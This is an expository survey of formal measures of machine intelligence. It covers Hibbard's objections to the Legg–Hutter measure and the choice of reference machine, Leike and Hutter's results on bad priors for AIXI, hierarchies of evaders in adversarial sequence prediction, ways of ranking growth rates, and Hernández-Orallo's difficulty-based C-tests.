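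Hibbard doesn't name a language or calculate any scores. An ordinary language is unlikely to have a one-letter command for a strange environment, but languages differ in what they make easy to write. A language with a built-in chess library would give chess environments far more weight. The proposal relies on a sensible choice of language and includes no mathematical test to exclude a rigged language.

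Hibbard later applied the finite view to the design of agents. AIXI is uncomputable because it considers programs that may never halt, and no general method can identify them all. The agents in chapter 4 of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* model the world only with programs of bounded memory. These programs declare all their arrays in advance, do not call themselves, and fix the number of passes through each loop before it starts, but they can make random choices. Hibbard argues that 10^124 bits would be enough to describe the observable universe for the next trillion years, since its information capacity, including gravity, grows with the square of its age.

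A program with n bits of memory corresponds to a table with up to 2ⁿ states. Hibbard prefers programs to tables because a program can state a law once and apply it in many situations. Given the history h of actions and observations so far, the agent adopts the single program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is its length in bits. For example, suppose q outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. Then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that simply stored the three digits would produce them with probability 1, so the agent prefers q if it is at least three bits shorter.

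Unlike AIXI's calculation, this search always ends. A program that stores the whole history has some length n and a value of 2^(−n). Every longer program has a lower value, because its probability cannot exceed 1, so the agent only has to check programs of up to n bits. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the history, which makes the method impractical without approximations. Hibbard also shows that the agent may never settle on the true program, however much it observes. Bounded memory makes the agent computable, but program lengths still depend on the language, so a rigged language could bias the agent's beliefs just as a rigged reference machine biases a score.

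### Replies on the choice of machine

According to Hibbard, Legg and Hutter cautioned that the choice of universal machine can affect the relative intelligence of agents, and they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. One version of this idea, which Hibbard repeats in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, is to pick the universal machine with the fewest states. This would exclude machines with a long built-in program for a complicated environment. It offers less protection against a bias toward simple environments, because these take up little space in a machine.

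Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that anyone who knows AIXI's first action can choose a weighting that gives it a very low score. In their environment, that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

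They also rig the machine that AIXI itself uses. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If AIXI's prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Following the policy never produces evidence against this environment, so AIXI never learns that it could deviate without losing all future reward. In a prediction task, it might stick to a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine.

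The choice of reference machine matters much less for a pure predictor than for an agent. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so a different reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may need extra exploration to correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter note that this exploration may require actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

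One result in AIXI's favor is that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and strictly better in one. Leike and Hutter also prove that the same is true of every agent, so the result does not set AIXI apart. If two agents ever choose differently after the same experience, some environment produces that experience and then gives a reward of 1 forever for one choice and 0 forever for the other. Another environment reverses these rewards. Together with Hibbard's Proposition 1, this implies that no ranking of two such agents holds on every reference machine.

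Hibbard wondered whether some machine could give all agents nearly the same Legg–Hutter score, Υ. His finite result counts every table, while Υ counts only the shortest program for each environment, and he saw that his construction would work for Υ if it counted all programs. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ that counts them all, and they build a machine that gives nearly equal scores to agents that care only about their first m rounds. When there are two actions, the first m bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses. If m is 1, each program that rewards left is matched by an equally long program that rewards right, so neither action is better.

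One could try to exclude bad machines by requiring that the chosen machine and a trusted one can simulate each other with short programs. But someone must choose the trusted machine, and a bad machine may still meet the requirement. If ε is 0.001, the machine that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy can run ordinary programs with only ten extra bits. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a trusted machine by treating simulation as a random walk among machines, in which a step from one machine to another is more likely if the translation program is short. He hoped to weight each machine by how often the walk visits it in the long run, but no stable frequencies exist.

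Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a condition that removes one bias. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so every environment has a mirror image in which gains become losses. They then require a symmetric machine, on which both have the same complexity. A machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with an extra bit that controls whether the rewards are reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, because it loses in each mirror image what it gains in the original.

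Symmetry does not prevent rigging, because the same step can be applied to Hibbard's rigged machine. μ and its mirror image would then each have a weight of 1/4 and together decide almost the whole score. Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the score's dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, to measure intelligence at chess, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

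Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, use a machine that is symmetric except at one environment and its mirror image. For agents that ignore rewards, all the other environments cancel out, so this one determines the score. It gives an initial reward of 1 and takes it back if the agent ever performs a forbidden action. An agent with a 1% chance of performing the action in each round and one with a 99% chance both score 0, because both will eventually perform it. They expect the objection that their machine is too contrived, and conjecture that more familiar machines have similar paradoxes, which are hard to exhibit because the sum is intractable.

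The choice of universal machine remains an open problem, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes it as a widely recognized main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach to show that Solomonoff's prior always includes worlds in which agent and environment are highly similar. The approach cannot solve the problem for Υ, because Υ's rankings change with the machine.

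Averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either, because it requires choosing a prior over the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses such a prior and finds that, if the prior includes all universal machines, the possible predictors are equivalent to those of ordinary Solomonoff induction.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the extra error of a predictor that is trained with one machine's weights and tested with another's. The bound grows with c + 4^c η, where c is the largest difference in complexity between the machines and η is the predictor's remaining error after training. It is the same for every environment and any number of predictions, but it can be very loose. In Hibbard's example, c is at least 11, and 4^11 is about 4 million. The bound also covers only prediction, where Leike and Hutter's traps for agents do not arise.

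*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone agree on one machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages and would account for the translation separately. Hibbard's ordinary programming language could serve the same purpose for intelligence tests. Everyone who used it could compare scores, but a group that chose another language might rank the same agents in the opposite order.

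## Grading an agent by the hardest set of environments it passes

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the Legg–Hutter measure would still give simple environments most of the weight. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that this favors easy environments, which is not how people judge human intelligence. He also objects that the measure counts rewards from the first round, whereas we give people time to learn before judging them.

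Hibbard therefore numbers sets of environments in order of increasing difficulty and grades an agent by the number of the hardest set it passes. The environments are the evaders of adversarial sequence prediction, and the agent is a predictor that passes a set if it learns to predict every evader in it. Hibbard wanted a scale with no upper limit. He points out that a test with a finite number of environments, such as the one Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed as a remedy in 2010, cannot distinguish between agents above some level of ability.

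### Levels defined by running time

In the first version, the levels differ in how long the evaders may compute. Hibbard takes the time limits from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute with ordinary arithmetic and loops that fix their number of passes before they start. Examples are n² and 2ⁿ. He puts all these functions in a list g₁, g₂, … and combines them into bounds:

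fₘ(k) = the largest value of gᵢ(j) for i ≤ m and j ≤ k.

If the list begins with n, n² and 2ⁿ, then f₁(5) = 5, f₂(5) = 25 and f₃(5) = 32. At k = 3, f₃ is 9 rather than 8 because 3² is larger than 2³. Because each bound takes the largest value so far, it never falls as k grows, and each level includes all the evaders of the level below.

Level m consists of the evaders whose running time stays within fₘ. A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns every evader at level m, or 0 if it fails the first level. Hibbard recommends putting slow-growing functions first, so that the test can measure low ability. In his example, the first hundred functions are the constants 1 to 100, and the next hundred are k, 2k, ..., 100k. At level 50, an evader has fewer than 50 steps for each digit, which is too few to read a long record of guesses.

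Any predictor that runs within a primitive recursive bound has a finite score, because an evader can simulate it and play the opposite of each guess. The evader takes somewhat longer than the predictor but still stays within some bound on the list. These finite scores have no upper limit, because for every m the brute-force predictor for fₘ passes level m. That predictor's running time is also primitive recursive, since it runs a known number of programs for a known number of steps.

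### Levels of finite machines

Hibbard's second version uses finite state machines. Each player has a table that maps its current state and the opponent's last digit to a new state and its next digit. Level m consists of all evaders with at most m states. With the starting state fixed, there are (2m)^(2m) tables with m states, which is 4 for one state, 256 for two and 46,656 for three.

Hibbard proves that for every m, a single predictor learns to predict all the evaders at level m, and a single evader beats all predictors with at most m states. The predictor applies the brute-force method to the finite list of evaders at that level. It is also a finite state machine, but much larger than any of those evaders.

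Level 1 is small enough to play through. An evader with a single state can only always play 0, always play 1, copy the last guess, or play the opposite of the last guess. (Hibbard sets the "guess" before round 1 to 0.) Suppose that the predictor lists the four in this order and is facing the last one:

1. It follows "always 0" and guesses 0. The evader plays 1, which rules out "always 0" and the copier.
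2. It follows "always 1" and guesses 1. The evader plays the opposite of the first guess, which is also 1.
3. It guesses 1 again. The evader plays 0, which rules out "always 1".

From round 4 on, the predictor follows the true evader and is always right. Against the other three evaders, it makes no errors after round 1. It therefore passes level 1, but it fails level 2, which includes an evader that alternates between 0 and 1. That evader's moves rule out all four candidates within two rounds, and the predictor then guesses 0 forever.

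Hibbard writes the full score as (m, t), where t is the number of rounds after which the predictor makes no more errors against any evader at level m. The predictor in the example scores (1, 3). A smaller t means faster learning, so this version measures how quickly an agent learns as well as what it can learn.

A predictor with k states always scores below 2k, because an evader with 2k states can keep track of the predictor's state and its own last digit, which is enough to work out the next guess and play the opposite. In principle, a computer could calculate the score. Two finite machines must eventually return to the same pair of states and digits, after which the game repeats, so the computer would only have to check the repeating part for errors. In practice, the number of evaders soon makes this impossible, since there are about 10^26 evader tables with ten states.

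### The corrected running time and two proofs

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, return to the Turing machine version and first correct a small error. The 2011 paper counts the steps an evader takes to produce its nth digit, but this number can depend on the predictor's guesses. For example, an evader might answer at once if every guess so far has been 0 and otherwise calculate for 2ⁿ steps. It would be fast against a predictor that always guesses 0 and slow against others, so it would have no definite level. Alexander and Hibbard define the running time as the maximum over all possible sequences of n guesses. For n = 2, this is the longest time the evader takes on any of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under this definition, the evader in the example counts as slow against every predictor.

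They then use a variant of the brute-force predictor to prove that predictors can reach every level. After n rounds, its candidates are the first n Turing machines on a standard list. It rejects any machine that gave a wrong digit within the time limits set by fₘ. It keeps a machine that only ran out of time in an earlier round, because the true evader may do that too, since the bound has to hold only for all large enough n. The predictor follows the first remaining machine that answers in time. As in the earlier proofs, it makes finitely many errors and is then always right.

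The score is nevertheless uncomputable. No program can even tell, for every pair of predictors, whether the first scores higher than the second. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve in every case:

1. A predictor that always guesses 1 has some finite score m, because it never learns the evader that always plays 0.
2. Let p be a predictor with a higher score, which exists because every level is reachable.
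3. For any program M, build a hybrid predictor. After n rounds, it runs M for n steps. It guesses 1 if M is still running and makes p's guess if M has stopped.
4. If M never stops, the hybrid always guesses 1 and scores m. If M stops, the hybrid eventually plays like p and scores more than m.

A program that compared the hybrid with the predictor in step 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. Step 4 needs a little more care, though Alexander and Hibbard treat it as obvious. By the time M stops, the evader has received a run of 1s that p might not have played, and these may affect its moves forever. In effect, p is then playing against a slightly slower evader that replaces p's first few guesses with 1s. The proof works if p can also beat evaders slightly slower than those at level m + 1, and such a p always exists.

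### Weak points of the score

A predictor that fails to learn even one evader at a level fails that level and every level above it. Suppose a predictor that reaches level 1,000 is changed to guess 1 for as long as its opponent has played only 0s. It loses every round to the evader that always plays 0, so it drops below the first level that includes this evader, although it can still learn opponents that eventually play a 1. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, its score would fall only by the weight of the environments in which the change does harm.

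An agent that makes one mistake in every million rounds also never learns any evader in Hibbard's sense, so it gets no credit for being right the rest of the time. Hibbard suggests letting a predictor pass if it is right in some fixed proportion of rounds, more than half but less than all. This would suit people and other fallible agents much better, but he doesn't work out the details.

The difference between two scores also means little. If the fourth function on the toy list is n³, it exceeds 2ⁿ only from n = 2 to n = 9. The bounds f₃ and f₄ are then the same from n = 10 on, so levels 3 and 4 contain the same evaders and no predictor can score exactly 3. If the fourth function is instead 2 to the power 2ⁿ, going from a score of 3 to 4 requires vastly more computation.

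All sufficiently strong predictors get the same score, infinity. Some computable functions eventually exceed every primitive recursive one. One version of the Ackermann function, for instance, starts with 1, 3, 7 and 61, and its next value is far too large to write out. A brute-force predictor with this function as its time bound passes every level, so it scores infinity. A predictor with a still faster-growing time bound gets the same score, even though it can learn additional evaders.

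Real agents have the opposite problem, because they all end up near the bottom. For any predictor with a finite memory, there is a Turing machine whose rules include the predictor's whole table and which plays the opposite of each guess. After n rounds, it needs only about n steps to work out its next digit. On the list that Hibbard suggested, this evader belongs to level 102, where the bound is 2n. No predictor with a finite memory could therefore score above 101, however large that memory is. Of the two versions, only the finite state one could rank such predictors.

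### Growth rates and the choice of ruler

Alexander and Hibbard argue that the 2011 measure combines two separate ideas. The first is that a predictor's intelligence depends on how fast the running times of the evaders it can beat grow. The second is to measure that growth against a numbered list of the primitive recursive functions that S.-C. Liu published in 1960, though measuring growth another way would give a different measure of intelligence.

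They prove that no ruler with real numbers can meet two conditions. If f is larger than g from some point on, f must get a higher number, and the numbers must have no upper limit. Suppose such a ruler exists. Then there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … whose numbers exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let

g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1.

Eventually g exceeds each of these functions, so its number must be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

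The theorem covers all functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, including uncomputable ones, but the running times of programs are a much smaller collection, which fits in a single list r₁, r₂, r₃, …. We can score a running time by adding 2^(−i) for every rᵢ that it eventually exceeds. The total s is below 1, and a running time that eventually exceeds another always has the larger total. The number s/(1 − s) then meets both of their conditions. Real numbers can therefore rank the running times of evaders, but the distances between those numbers depend on an arbitrary list, and nobody could calculate them in general.

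Alexander and Hibbard also argue informally that real numbers may be unable to measure intelligence. There might be an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another agent more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" means by at least one point, the scores in the series grow without limit, so no real number is high enough for the other agent. The argument depends on that assumption, since the series could otherwise score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the other agent could score 1.

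Their alternatives use other kinds of scale:

- **Big-O classes.** Computer scientists write O(n²) for the functions that eventually stay below some constant multiple of n². A predictor belongs to this class if it learns every evader with such a running time. The classes are familiar and fine-grained, but one predictor belongs to many of them and has no single score.
- **Ordinals.** These numbers continue past the whole numbers, starting with ω, the first infinite one. In one system, the ordinals 5, ω, ω + 1, ω² and ω^ω stand for the functions 5, n, n + 1, n² and nⁿ. A predictor gets a single, meaningful score, but each system stops somewhere and gives infinity to every predictor beyond that point.
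- **Hyperreal numbers.** This system includes infinite numbers and assigns one to every function. If f is larger at even n and g at odd n, a rule for deciding which sets of n count as a majority settles the comparison. Such rules exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly.
- **Surreal numbers.** This still larger system gives every predictor a single score. It depends on the same kind of rule, and on an arbitrary choice of how to fit the hyperreal numbers into it.

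The majority rule comes from Alexander's earlier *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), in which environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. With infinitely many environments, some voting rules avoid the problem with Hibbard's rigged reference machine, where a single environment dictates the result.

### Can the game stand in for general intelligence?

All these scales measure skill at one game. Alexander and Hibbard extend them to general agents by imagining an obedient AI that understands ordinary language. Someone tells the AI to play the predictor, then cuts off all its input except the evader's digits. Its score as a predictor can then serve as a measure of its intelligence.

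They accept that an AI might be poor at this game and excellent at other things, or the reverse, and that one could use a chess rating in the same way. They prefer the prediction game because prediction seems closely connected with intelligence and because the game has no best player. For every predictor, another learns the same evaders and at least one more.

It is useful for a test to have no best player, but that doesn't make the test general. The brute-force predictor can reach any level but can do nothing else, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent can hold a conversation or plan a journey. A low score is somewhat more informative, since a generally intelligent agent should notice simple patterns in its opponent's play. But the test requires an agent never to err again after a certain point, so a capable agent could still score low because of rare slips.

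Alexander and Hibbard also consider that the AI might play by trying, in turn, the brute-force method with each time bound it knows to be computable. Its score would then depend on which very fast-growing functions it knows, and they expect it to find these through its knowledge of large ordinals. In that case the game would mainly test a specialized area of mathematical logic.

### Other ways to give hard tasks more weight

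Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues published their own answer, *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), in the same conference volume as Hibbard's. They point out that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks, so a measure that favors simple tasks may rank the program higher. They consider it arbitrary to fix this by setting a minimum complexity, as Hibbard's 2009 paper does. They also object that an environment drawn at random by program length would almost never contain other agents, whereas human intelligence evolved among them. Chimpanzees and young children perform similarly on tasks about space, quantity and causality, but the children do better on social tasks.

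They propose what they call the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the two discoverers of natural selection. It begins with a random environment and several random agents, with simple ones the most likely. At each step, an agent with an average reward of R, between −1 and 1, dies with probability

δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

and a new agent takes its place. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the most successful agents have a 1% chance of dying at each step and the least successful 11%. Now and then a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favors agents that can cope with one another over specialists in one environment. The longer the process runs, the more capable the surviving agents tend to be.

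Nobody can run this process exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and computable versions would be far too slow. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest a practical substitute: the agents that do best in one test become part of the environment for the next. Like Hibbard's levels, these tests get harder without limit, but the difficulty comes from what the other agents can do rather than how long they may compute. An agent can also cooperate with the others where the rewards allow it, which is impossible in matching pennies. The results depend on which agents enter, and a highly intelligent agent may do worse than a simpler one in an early test. The researchers suggest reintroducing such agents later, but they report no experiments.

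In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) keeps a weighted total but bases it on difficulty. In the C-test, which he helped develop in the 1990s, test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Each sequence's difficulty is rated by the length of the program that generates it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. In preliminary experiments, people's results matched these ratings and correlated with their IQ scores.

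The program that generates a letter sequence is also the solution to the problem, but in an interactive environment the generating program and the solution can differ, as in Legg and Hutter's complex environment that rewards every action. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable average result. By this definition, Legg and Hutter's environment is as easy as possible, and an environment that never gives a reward is infinitely difficult.

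The agent's score is the equally weighted sum of its success rates at all levels of difficulty. The total stays finite without the shrinking weights of the Legg–Hutter measure. If an agent's program is 80 bits long, it cannot succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, because its own program would then be shorter than the task's shortest solution. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), a longer version of the paper, notes that an agent that can do everything up to difficulty 2h would score twice as much as one that stops at h.

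This answers Hibbard's first complaint without failing an agent for one missed task. Two agents can still get the same total if one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, so Hernández-Orallo recommends looking at the whole curve of success against difficulty. The reference machine still matters because it determines how much each task counts within its level.

Program length alone does not capture the kind of difficulty that Hibbard's levels measure, because the brute-force predictor is a short program that takes an enormous amount of computation to run. But if difficulty includes running time, the total may be infinite, since a short policy may solve tasks of any difficulty by running long enough. Hernández-Orallo then needs either a limit on computing steps or weights that favor some difficulties over others.

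He returns to the C-test in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which is meant for machines more capable than the people who write the tests. He generates problems from known mechanisms and uses each mechanism's program length and running time to set an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. The AI systems he tested succeed less often as difficulty rises, and current frontier models cannot solve the hardest problems he can certify.
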